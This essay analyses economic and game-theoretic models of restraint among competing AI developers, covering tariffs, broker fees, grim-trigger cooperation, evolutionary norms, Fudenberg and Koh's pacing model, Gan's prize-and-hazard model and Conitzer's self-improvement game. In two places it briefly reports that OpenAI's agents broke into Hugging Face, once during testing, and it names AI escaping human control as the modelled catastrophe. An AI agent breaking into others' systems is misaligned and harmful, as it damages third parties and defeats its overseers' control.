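A club can also penalise outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries limiting their emissions should charge a uniform tariff on imports from countries that did not. In his model, small penalties could hold together a large coalition making deep cuts, but without penalties only agreements that achieved very little were stable. Countries may be willing to impose a tariff because it brings in revenue. AI developers could refuse to supply outsiders with computing power or data, but they would lose sales, and competition law might treat the refusal as an illegal boycott. A government could more easily penalise outsiders by keeping their products off its market.

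Even a club that can exclude outsiders may have trouble keeping its members. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows that some people may do better by staying out until others have created the shared benefit, then negotiating for access. Once seven developers have done the research, letting an eighth use it costs them little. They might sell it access for 2, which would leave it better off than if it had joined at a cost of 3. To keep its members, the club would have to refuse to sell at that price.

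### A pact between a leader and a laggard

Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) studies a form of issue linkage that might slow a race between two states. The leading state shares some of its discoveries, and in return the trailing state gives up a dangerous line of research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building weapons.

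In each period of their model, each state decides whether to do research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. One of the discoveries will eventually lead to "transformative AI", which benefits the first state to reach it and harms the other. Neither state knows how many discoveries that will take.

Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, they race from then on. The leader is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state is trying out new technology.

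Whether the pact works may depend on how far behind the laggard is. In one example, where a developer beaten to transformative AI loses 4 per period, the pact works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little danger to go on sharing. Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When the loss is 1 instead of 4, the pact fails at every gap because the leader isn't worried enough to share even when the laggard is close behind.

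Whether the gap must fall in a middle range depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they bring only small benefits, the two states can avoid a race whenever the gap is large enough, and the laggard may give up even without a pact. If they are valuable enough, both states race whatever the gap.

Stafford and Trager find cases in which sharing discoveries works but cash does not. If the leader pays the laggard not to do research, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this, so it would start racing before the gap got that large. The leader expects this and would stop paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the deal never begins. Sharing discoveries avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race again. In some other cases, cash works and sharing does not.

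Stafford and Trager find conditions under which the pact holds even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard has less to gain from cheating when transformative AI is far off, or when accidents are likely or severe.

Their real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them. After countries without the weapons objected to the first draft, the United States and the Soviet Union added guarantees about sharing peaceful technology. But historians disagree about how far the treaty was a bargain of this kind. Some studies also find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

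The comparison with AI may be too hopeful. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that some features of AI could make non-proliferation less effective than it has been for nuclear weapons. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Accidents in Stafford and Trager's model harm both sides, but the same kind of exchange could help when only one side is harmed. If A's careless research harms B, and B is ahead, B can offer discoveries that A wants. A steady supply of them would give A a reason to keep its promise, which a single payment would not. But when companies overtake one another every few months, the laggard may be too close to the lead to accept.

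### Paying a broker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes that developers cooperate through a broker. The broker would find companies that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or research, and charge them a fee for each deal. Cooperation speeds up their work, which increases the risk of a disaster, so the fee would equal the expected extra damage. The money would fund AI safety research.

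Suppose two companies could gain 10 between them by cooperating, but arranging the deal themselves would cost 12, so without a broker they don't cooperate. Now suppose a broker can arrange the deal at almost no cost, and the deal would add 6 in expected damage to others. The broker charges the companies 6, which leaves each with a gain of 2. If the added damage were 15, the fee would be more than the 10 they stood to gain, and they would rightly decline.

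After the broker has introduced two companies, they might try to make their next deal without it. Kapelko would exclude any company that did so. Avoiding the fee once would save each company 3, but an excluded company would lose 2 on every later deal, so a company that expected at least two more deals would have reason to stay.

This plan needs no government to compel anyone, but it relies on several strong assumptions. Direct deals have to be expensive, or companies would have little use for the broker. If a company cheats and is excluded, the others have to respect the exclusion. Somebody also has to estimate the extra damage, and Kapelko admits there is no accepted measure of it.

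The research must also make AI safer without making it much more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the work speeds up AI development, arranging more deals cannot solve the problem. In the stricter version of his model, a very large number of deals is counterproductive even if only a small share of the work has this effect.

A more basic objection is that if direct deals are too expensive to happen, the broker creates the extra speed that it then charges for. The arrangement then makes the world safer only if each unit spent on research prevents more than one unit of damage. Kapelko would also let the participants vote on the fee, and they would have an interest in keeping it low.

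His model does not cover one-way harm, because it assumes every company faces the same loss from a disaster. In the example at the start of this section, A would pay for help with its computing but would still have no reason of its own to protect B.

### Victims outside the coalition

The public is even less able to bargain than B. Suppose the units are millions of dollars, and A's harm of 5 is spread evenly over five million people instead of falling on B, so that each person loses one dollar. Together they could pay A the $3 million that restraint costs, but it isn't worth anyone's time to organise the payment. Coase recognised this problem with smoke that affects a vast number of people, and suggested direct government regulation as an alternative to bargaining.

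An agreement among developers may do nothing for the public. Suppose A and B each cause a harm of 5 to the other and 20 to the public. Full safeguards would cost each of them 3 and prevent all of the harm. They could instead agree only to keep their agents away from each other's systems, which would cost each of them 1 but would not protect anyone else. Each developer gains 2 from full safeguards and 4 from the narrower agreement, so they choose the narrower one, and the public goes on losing 40. If the narrower agreement had been impossible, A and B would have had reason to agree on full safeguards, which would also have protected the public.

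A coalition can also act as a cartel. Suppose that delaying new models costs each developer 3 in lost sales but earns it an extra 4 from higher prices. The developers would then want to delay even if their models were harmless. If the models are dangerous, the public may benefit from the delay, but the developers will choose its length to maximize their profits. They would also have no reason to adopt safety measures that cost them money without raising prices.

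Some people nevertheless see a use for cartels. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses of AI. The collection also lists competition versus collusion among the dilemmas governments face.

A government could let rival developers cooperate only if their agreement also protects outsiders. In the example of A and B, it could forbid the narrower agreement and permit full safeguards, from which each developer would still gain 2.

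## Can repeated dealings sustain restraint without a contract?

Rival developers deal with one another for years, so each can decide whether to hold back next quarter based on what the others did this quarter. A developer may hold back without a contract or a payment if the others would stop holding back once it did.

Firms that deal with each other repeatedly sometimes keep prices high without a contract. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes how a few large sellers can coordinate without an explicit agreement and raise their profits at consumers' expense. AI developers might coordinate on safety in the same way, which would be useful because contracts between them are hard to arrange. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that he would prefer a pause if every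 competitor paused too. He added that an enforceable agreement to slow down was "very hard" to have.

### How patient the developers must be

In a repeated version of the coalition example, the ten developers choose every quarter, again with *V* = 10, *c* = 2.5 and *d* = 1. Each holds back as long as everyone else has done so, and after any breach it never holds back again. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*.

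A developer that keeps to the rule gets 7.5 every quarter. One that breaks it gets 10 this quarter, while the others are still holding back, and 1 in every later quarter. Its choice depends on its *discount factor*, *δ*, which is the value today of one unit received next quarter. An impatient developer has a *δ* near 0 and a patient one has a *δ* near 1. Restraint pays if

(*V* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *V* + *δ*(*V* − (*n* − 1)*d*)/(1 − *δ*),

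which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ *c*/((*n* − 1)*d*).

The breaker saves *c* every quarter, starting now, but from next quarter it also suffers (*n* − 1)*d*, the harm the others had been sparing it. With these numbers, *δ* must be at least 2.5/9, or about 0.28, for restraint to hold. A company that can earn 15% a year on its money has a quarterly *δ* of about 0.97, so the condition looks easy to meet.

A detection lag, the time the others take to discover a breach, makes the condition on *δ* stricter. If a breach stays hidden for four quarters, the breaker saves 2.5 in each of them before the harm begins. The fourth power of *δ* must then reach 0.28, so *δ* must be at least about 0.73. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm with hidden capabilities can build a lead before its rival responds.

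| Developers | Lowest *δ* if the others respond after one quarter | Lowest *δ* if they respond after four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none is high enough | none is high enough |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

Restraint gets easier to sustain here as the number of developers grows, whereas the stable coalition had four members regardless of that number. The results differ because these developers all give up restraint after a single breach, while the remaining members of a coalition continued it whenever that suited them. The threat is believable in one sense, since a developer that expects the others to give up restraint does best to give it up too. But it is hard to imagine 49 companies doing so forever because the fiftieth broke the rule.

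Never holding back is also an equilibrium for any value of *δ*. Repetition makes restraint possible, but the developers still have to come to expect it of one another.

### Why patience does not help under one-way harm

When only A does harm, B has no restraint to withdraw. In the one-way example, holding back leaves A worse off by 2 every quarter, whatever B does. The harm B can threaten replaces (*n* − 1)*d* in the condition. That harm is zero, so no discount factor is high enough to make A hold back, even if A values the distant future as much as the present.

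Askell and colleagues note that cooperation becomes more likely in such cases if the parties can bargain over the gains, and repetition can help them keep the bargain. In the earlier example, restraint cost A 3 a month and B paid it 4. If B pays at the start of each month, A could take the 4 and go ahead anyway, but it would then lose a net gain of 1 in every later month. A keeps its word if its monthly *δ* is at least 0.75. If B pays at the end of the month instead, B has a reason to cheat, and its *δ* must be at least 0.8 for it to keep paying. Sufficiently patient parties can therefore sustain restraint without a contract, but B must still pay A.

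### What weakens the threat

As in the coalition of ten, the nine careful developers would harm themselves by punishing a breach. A developer that expects them to overlook a breach therefore has little reason to fear punishment.

A shorter penalty is easier to believe. Suppose everyone stops cooperating for one quarter after a breach and then resumes. The developer that cheated gains 2.5 in the quarter of the breach and loses 6.5 in the next, when it gets 1 instead of 7.5, so a *δ* of about 0.38 is enough to deter it. But a developer that hid its breach for a year would already have gained 10, so the penalty would have to last at least two quarters.

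Developers can sometimes withdraw their restraint from the breaker alone. If the harm comes from software agents that overload websites, the nine could keep their agents away from one another's sites but let them overload the breaker's. The breaker would suffer the full harm of 9 and the nine would lose nothing more, though the breaker's customers would suffer too. Developers can't single out the breaker this way when the restraint is keeping a model's weights private.

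**New firms enter.** In *Market Entry, Fighting Brands and Tacit Collusion*, Bourreau, Sun and Verboven studied three French mobile operators that had limited their product ranges to avoid taking sales from their own existing products. When a low-cost rival entered the market, each operator launched a cheap brand to compete with it. The economists could explain these launches only as a breakdown of tacit collusion.

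A careless newcomer to AI would change the condition only if it took customers from careful companies, because its harm would fall on the ten developers whether or not they held back. Suppose, as in the earlier example of delayed models, that restraint costs a developer 1 more for each unrestrained rival. Three newcomers raise the cost from 2.5 to 5.5 and the lowest workable *δ* from 0.28 to 0.61. Seven raise the cost to 9.5, more than the harm of 9 that the ten can threaten one another with, so restraint ends.

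**One developer may win.** The threat works only if there is a next quarter in which to carry it out. Suppose that each quarter there is a 25% chance that some developer gets so far ahead that its rivals' restraint no longer matters to it. That reduces an ordinary company's *δ* from 0.97 to 0.72, just too low to prevent a breach that stays hidden for a year. The breach itself might also give the developer that lead, and the punishment would then come too late.

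If the developers knew which quarter would be the last, they would have no reason to hold back in it. They would then have nothing to threaten one another with in the quarter before, and so on back to the start. Askell and colleagues think very rapid progress could similarly make responsible development more like a game that companies play only once.

**Accidents can look like breaches.** Askell and colleagues warn that there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it, and that a company may spend too little on safety without meaning to. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, a rival could not easily have told whether OpenAI had neglected safety or been unlucky.

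Suppose each of the ten developers has a 2% chance per quarter of an accident that the others mistake for a breach. Under the grim trigger, restraint would last less than a year and a half on average, even if nobody broke the rule. If the penalty lasted one quarter, they would hold back about 85% of the time. Askell and her co-authors see value in some forgiveness because it can stop a mistake from starting a spiral of distrust. But a forgiving rule also encourages developers to pass off real breaches as accidents.

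### Five factors that help

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The right-hand column below gives each one in the model's terms.

| Factor | Meaning | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Confidence that the others will cooperate | Leaves *c* and *d* as they are, but the openness that builds trust also shortens the detection lag |
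| Shared upside | Large gains when everyone cooperates | Adds to what a breaker later loses, as a higher *d* would |
| Low exposure | Little loss from cooperating alone | Lowers the part of *c* that grows when rivals press on |
| Low advantage | Little gain from exploiting others' cooperation | Lowers *c*; a shorter detection lag also reduces the gain |
| Shared downside | Large losses when nobody cooperates | Raises *d* |

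Trust would not be enough to sustain restraint if the developers dealt with each other only once. In the two-developer example of mutual harm, holding back lowers a developer's payoff by 2 whether or not it trusts its rival. For repeated dealings, Askell and her co-authors therefore define trust as confidence that the other side will cooperate if you do and will not if you don't. Suppose one of the ten developers, by holding back this quarter, raises by 29 percentage points the chance that the other nine will all hold back next quarter. That increase is worth about 2.5 to the developer, just enough to offset what it loses by holding back.

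OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries. Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell their products in the European Union, so a company that complied lost little if a rival did not (low exposure). A company that departs from the USB standard gains little, because its connectors won't fit most devices (low advantage).

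The American nuclear industry is the example of shared downside. After the Three Mile Island accident, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates power plants and shares the results within the industry. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the institute more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with real sanctions. If so, its success did not depend on repeated dealings alone.

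The factors can also work against each other. A developer could reduce its exposure by defending its services better against its rivals' agents, but that would lower *d* and so weaken the threat that sustains restraint. If better defences cut *d* from 1 to 0.25, the most that nine rivals could threaten would be 2.25 per quarter, less than the 2.5 that each developer gives up through restraint. Each developer would be better off without restraint, getting 7.75 instead of 7.5, but members of the public who had benefited from the restraint and had no such defences would be worse off.

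### Norms that spread by imitation

The grim trigger assumes that developers look ahead. Evolutionary models assume instead that people copy whoever is doing well, and ask which habits spread.

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni model a population of 100 AI researchers who interact in random groups of up to 20 and choose whether to follow an ethical guideline. Those who follow it give up part of what they have. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in the group may lose some or all of what they have, including those who followed it. Researchers then compare their results with others' and tend to copy the more successful, with some random experimentation.

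Cooperation was easier to sustain when cooperators gave up less, when people thought failure more likely or more damaging, and when groups were smaller. In most cases, it was also easier to sustain when a smaller share of the group had to cooperate. Full cooperation was rarely the only stable outcome.

Group size can determine whether cooperating is worthwhile. Suppose each member gives up 0.1 by cooperating and expects to lose 0.5 unless at least half the group cooperates. A member's choice matters only if the group is otherwise exactly one cooperator short. If each of the others is as likely to cooperate as not, that happens 38% of the time in a group of four and 18% of the time in a group of twenty. Cooperating is then worth 0.19 in the small group, which is more than the 0.1 given up, but only 0.09 in the large one. Larger groups did better in the grim-trigger table because a single breach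 made everyone else stop cooperating, a response this model leaves out.

LaCroix and Mohseni recommend small, decentralised groups and modest guidelines that require one thing at a time. They also suggest that letting people choose their own groups would help cooperation spread. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because their simulations assign people to groups at random.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies promises backed by punishment. In its model, two companies race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Unsafe development is free and 1.5 times as fast as safe development, but a company that wins through unsafe development may lose everything in a disaster. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses the same kind of race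 to study sanctions and rewards. Han and his co-authors worry that punishing every company that takes a risk will also stop companies from taking worthwhile risks.

This model therefore lets companies choose whether to commit to safety before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both companies agree to it, and only a company that breaks its commitment can be slowed down as punishment. Some companies commit and keep their word, some commit and cheat, and others refuse to commit. The most important type keeps its word, punishes cheats and develops unsafely against any company that won't commit. As in the other model, companies in a population of 100 copy whichever strategy has been doing best.

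When the risk of disaster was low, companies that openly refused to commit came to dominate. At intermediate risk, companies that committed and punished cheats dominated instead, and at high risk most companies acted safely without any commitment. The results were similar when an outside institution punished the cheats. Some cheats survived where punishment hurt them too little relative to how much it hurt the punisher.

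In Han and colleagues' model, "low risk" includes any chance of disaster below 33%. Below that level, their formula makes unsafe development better for the group, because the only loss they count is the winner's own. If a disaster also harmed the public, the acceptable risk would be much lower, and a company that openly refused to commit would be no more desirable than one that broke its commitment. The model also assumes that commitments are binding, and Han and colleagues suggest enforcing them with legal contracts, so it does not show that promises alone would hold.

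The threat to respond to unsafe development with unsafe development can be weak in these races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar game, in which two unsafe companies each earn more per round than two safe ones. Over the whole game, two safe companies can expect 59 each, while two unsafe companies can each expect 68 times their chance of avoiding disaster. Both companies are better off being safe only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%.

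Evolutionary models are most useful for large populations, such as thousands of researchers or start-ups deciding whether to adopt a common practice. They can show which changes make a norm more likely to spread, though LaCroix and Mohseni regard their results as tentative hypotheses that need testing against evidence. The models are a poor guide to what a handful of leading companies will do. Those companies plan ahead as well as imitate, and their contest could end well before the models' long-run averages applied. If there are five companies and one changes its mind, a fifth of the population has changed, and the other four can respond to that company directly.

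## What changes when a catastrophe would strike every developer?

In the earlier two-developer table for a shared catastrophe, each developer had a selfish reason to hold back if the other did. But each chose only once, between two options. Real developers can change speed every month, safety research goes on while they wait, and finishing first may be worth a great deal.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams each decide how careful to be, and they may give up safety to finish first. The risk of disaster depends on the teams' abilities, their hostility to one another and what they know. Abraham, Kavner and Moon object in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the model leaves out the incentives behind the teams' decisions to invest.

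Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn take up the same problem in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that an industry with fixed total resources puts more of them into speed when it has more firms.

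In both models, developers decide once and for all, so none of them can slow down in response to a rival that does.

### A race with a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A firm's speed ranges from 0, a complete pause, to 1, called racing. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year at full speed adds one unit.

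Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises by half a unit a year, and a firm at full speed advances faster than that.

The danger depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The *hazard*, *λ*, is the rate at which disasters arrive. A hazard of 8% a year means a chance of about 8% that disaster strikes within the year. The hazard may rise as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold rises to their level.

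A firm's profit grows at a rate of *α* times its own speed minus *β* times its rival's speed, where *α* is larger than *β*. Development costs nothing. With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.1, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both go at half speed. If one firm races while its rival goes at half speed, the racing firm's profit grows by 15%.

Suppose both firms start level on the threshold, each earning 1 a year, and the hazard is the same everywhere above it. They can *pace*, which means advancing at speed *g* so that they stay exactly on the threshold, or they can race. If *r* is the yearly discount rate, each firm's future profits are worth

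- 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace, and
- 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)) if both race.

The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, because a firm collects next year's profit only if no disaster comes first. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left side is the risk that racing adds, and the right side is the extra growth. With *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.15, the firms break even at a hazard of 5% a year.

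| Hazard per year | Value to each firm if both race | Value to each firm if both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 |

A hazard of 2% a year gives an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. Most people would not call that risk low, yet both firms are better off racing.

### When racing and pacing are equilibria

The table shows what the firms would choose if they decided together. To find the equilibria, we have to check whether either firm would gain by changing its plan while the other does not.

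Fudenberg and Koh focus on two pairs of plans. In the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, then pauses until either its rival or the threshold catches up. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it together.

Under the racing profile, a firm on the threshold might have a small lead over a rival that always races. Until the rival catches up, the leader can avoid all danger by dropping to half speed. But it then gives up 10% growth, rather than the 5% it would give up if its rival slowed down too. It therefore slows down only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 10% here. Below that, the racing profile is an equilibrium. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up ends up with about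 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

Under the pacing profile, a firm that breaks away and races forever gets at least what it would have got if both had raced, since the danger is the same and a slower rival can only help its profits. Pacing therefore can't last if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much, the pacing profile is an equilibrium, so the lower limit is the same 5% as in the joint comparison. The upper limit of 10% does not depend on what the firms would choose together.

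| Hazard per year | Is the racing profile an equilibrium? | Is the pacing profile an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Yes | No |
| 5% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% | No | Yes |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

At 8%, both firms prefer pacing, but each would race if it were sure the other would, so they face a coordination problem. Faster safety research would help by making pacing less of a sacrifice. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower limit would fall from 5% to 2% and the upper limit from 10% to 4%.

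The firms may also start pacing themselves too late. If they are tied but already above the threshold, they have to stop advancing until the threshold reaches them, and they remain exposed to the existing danger while they wait. With a hazard of 8%, they prefer waiting to racing only if the wait is shorter than about 2.3 years, and with a hazard of 12%, they would wait up to 3.9 years. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, firms that follow the pacing profile race.

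These results cover plans that depend only on where the firms now stand. Firms that also respond to past conduct can use the grim trigger from the repeated game, racing forever once either firm departs from pacing. For hazards that never exceed the upper limit, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find cases in which both firms could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, so the most profitable agreement is not the safe one.

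### Hidden capabilities

Companies finish models before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. The rival sees the system only when the firm deploys it, which is also when the profits and the danger begin.

A firm that secretly starts racing during a one-year lag gets half a unit ahead before its rival finds out. The rival can then race as well, but it will never close the gap, because neither can go faster than full speed. In the example, the longest lag at which pacing survives is about

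- 1 year if the hazard is 5.5%,
- 2 years if it is 6%, and
- 8 years if it is 8%.

Below 5%, pacing fails with any lag, and at 10% or more it can survive any lag. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release.

The assumption that a system does no harm before deployment is doubtful, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested. If a system can do harm during testing, a developer that races in secret would expose its rival to a danger the rival doesn't know about, as well as to losing its lead.

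### If the disaster spares the firms

Suppose the disaster ruins members of the public but doesn't affect the firms' profits. The hazard drops out of the formula for the value of racing, which becomes 1/(0.15 − 0.10), or 20, while pacing is still worth 10. Racing is then the only equilibrium, however large the hazard.

Here the developers wouldn't even want an agreement, because each gains more from its own progress (*α*) than it loses from its rival's (*β*), and so both prefer to race. In the earlier case of mutual harm, they preferred joint restraint but could not trust one another to keep to it. If *β* were larger than *α*, which Fudenberg and Koh exclude, both firms would gain by slowing down together, but they would be acting as a cartel to protect their profits.

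A disaster might ruin the developers only some of the time, with probability *s*, in which case *sλ* replaces *λ*. Pacing is then worth as much as racing only if *s* is at least 62.5% when the hazard is 8%, or at least 25% when the hazard is 20%. Whether the risk of catastrophe leads developers to hold back therefore depends on how likely they think a disaster is to ruin them too. A developer that expects to survive the most likely disasters is closer to the case of one-way harm.

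### The prize and the hazard

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn more as they advance, but the race has no finish line. Gan adds a prize for commercial leadership and asks how much of the race that prize explains.

His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capabilities research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stand to gain, including their chance of the prize. In the main case, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, and a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

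Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger at every later stage. A delay therefore makes later systems safer, though it also prolongs exposure to the current ones. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

Suppose a rule makes all three developers wait a month. Each loses 0.25% through discounting, and its chance of winning the prize doesn't change. The developers would accept the delay if it reduced the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

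A developer that waits alone loses the same 0.25%, plus another 2.5% through its lower chance of the prize. It also removes only its own third of the hazard. So it waits only if a month's delay by all three would be worth at least 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%. In symbols, it requires

value of a month ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is now the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Here these are 3, 0.0025, 0.075 and 0.5.

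| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They act separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the share that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

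The common rule serves the developers rather than society. Gan leaves out the benefits of AI to customers and any losses from a catastrophe beyond the developers' own.

The share of the improvement that comes from removing the contest, by making the prize independent of speed, depends on whether that change is made first or second. Made first, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan also tries the opposite order, in which each developer first has to count all the hazard it creates while the contest continues. That lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterward accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65%.

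The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. Each developer ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates, so every advantage of speed, including a better chance of the prize, weighs three times as much against the danger as it would if the developer counted the whole hazard.

**Restraint by one developer.** If one developer alone adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as if the same rule bound all three. The careful developer would give up most of its chance of the prize to achieve this. If the prize were smaller relative to the companies' other value, rivals would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

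If a rule required every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, developers would race harder and put all of the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to 54%, but adding a speed limit would reduce it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

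In Gan's model, catastrophe is less likely with fewer developers, with a chance of 53% for two and 81% for four. In the repeated game, by contrast, having more developers made restraint easier to sustain. Developers in Gan's model make no threats, and each new one is another rival for the prize.

### What open source would do

Gan's most surprising result is that open source could slow the race as much as the common rule could. Open source here means that every developer publishes all its discoveries about capabilities at once, so all three work from the same frontier.

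No developer can then get ahead of the others, so racing no longer improves its chance of the prize. If one of the three developers does a little more research, it brings the arrival date forward for everyone, by a third as much as if all three had done so. It also adds a third as much to the danger. Because the benefit and the danger shrink by the same proportion, the developer weighs one against the other as the group would.

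Real open source falls short of this in ways that Gan acknowledges. A developer that publishes six months late has a six-month lead. It can also keep its best research private, and its published research helps foreign rivals as well as domestic ones.

A developer that publishes its research while others keep theirs secret helps them overtake it, so open source, like a speed limit, requires an agreement among developers. The catastrophe in Gan's model comes from AI that escapes human control, rather than from criminals who use it. Publishing the weights of AI systems along with the research might slow the race but also make dangerous systems available to anyone.

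### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes his figures as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements, not measurements, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers use half of their computing power for capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. Discounting and ignored hazard explain only a small part of such a fast race, so the contest has to explain the rest. The large role of the prize therefore results partly from the assumed speed.

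How much the contest matters depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 25% at full speed instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, an average of 44%. The ignored hazard then matters slightly more than the contest.

The calibration fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes 50% an equilibrium. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so going through it quickly reduces exposure more. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals choose 50% does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can than by matching them. If Gan keeps the original contest strength instead of refitting it, the developers still race, choosing the maximum of 95%.

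The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and ignored hazard are then enough to push developers beyond 50% without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so they should be lower than Gan's figure, but they are close enough to 11.8% that the calibration could fail.

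The comparison between one developer's restraint and a common rule seems more robust than the exact split between prize and hazard. For a wide range of values, a developer that slows down alone loses ground while its rivals continue to create danger. The 27% figure can't be assumed to hold as widely.

### Do the risks add up?

Gan assumes that each developer adds its own danger, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leader matters. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares the two possibilities in a simpler game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which does the same. A player that starts the process gains 1, but each process started does an expected damage of *z* to each player.

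If the risks add up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B starts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2*z*, 1 − 2*z* | 1 − *z*, −*z* |
| **A does not** | −*z*, 1 − *z* | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by starting and loses *z*. It therefore starts if *z* is below 1. Conitzer works through three values.

- At *z* = 1/4, both players start and get 1/2 each, which is better for them than if neither had started.
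- At *z* = 3/4, both start and get −1/2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- At *z* = 3/2, neither starts, because each would harm itself more than it gained.

With two developers, the dilemma arises when the danger is between 1/2 and 1. With five, it would begin at 1/5, since each developer would suffer from five processes. Adding developers therefore lowers the level of danger at which the dilemma begins.

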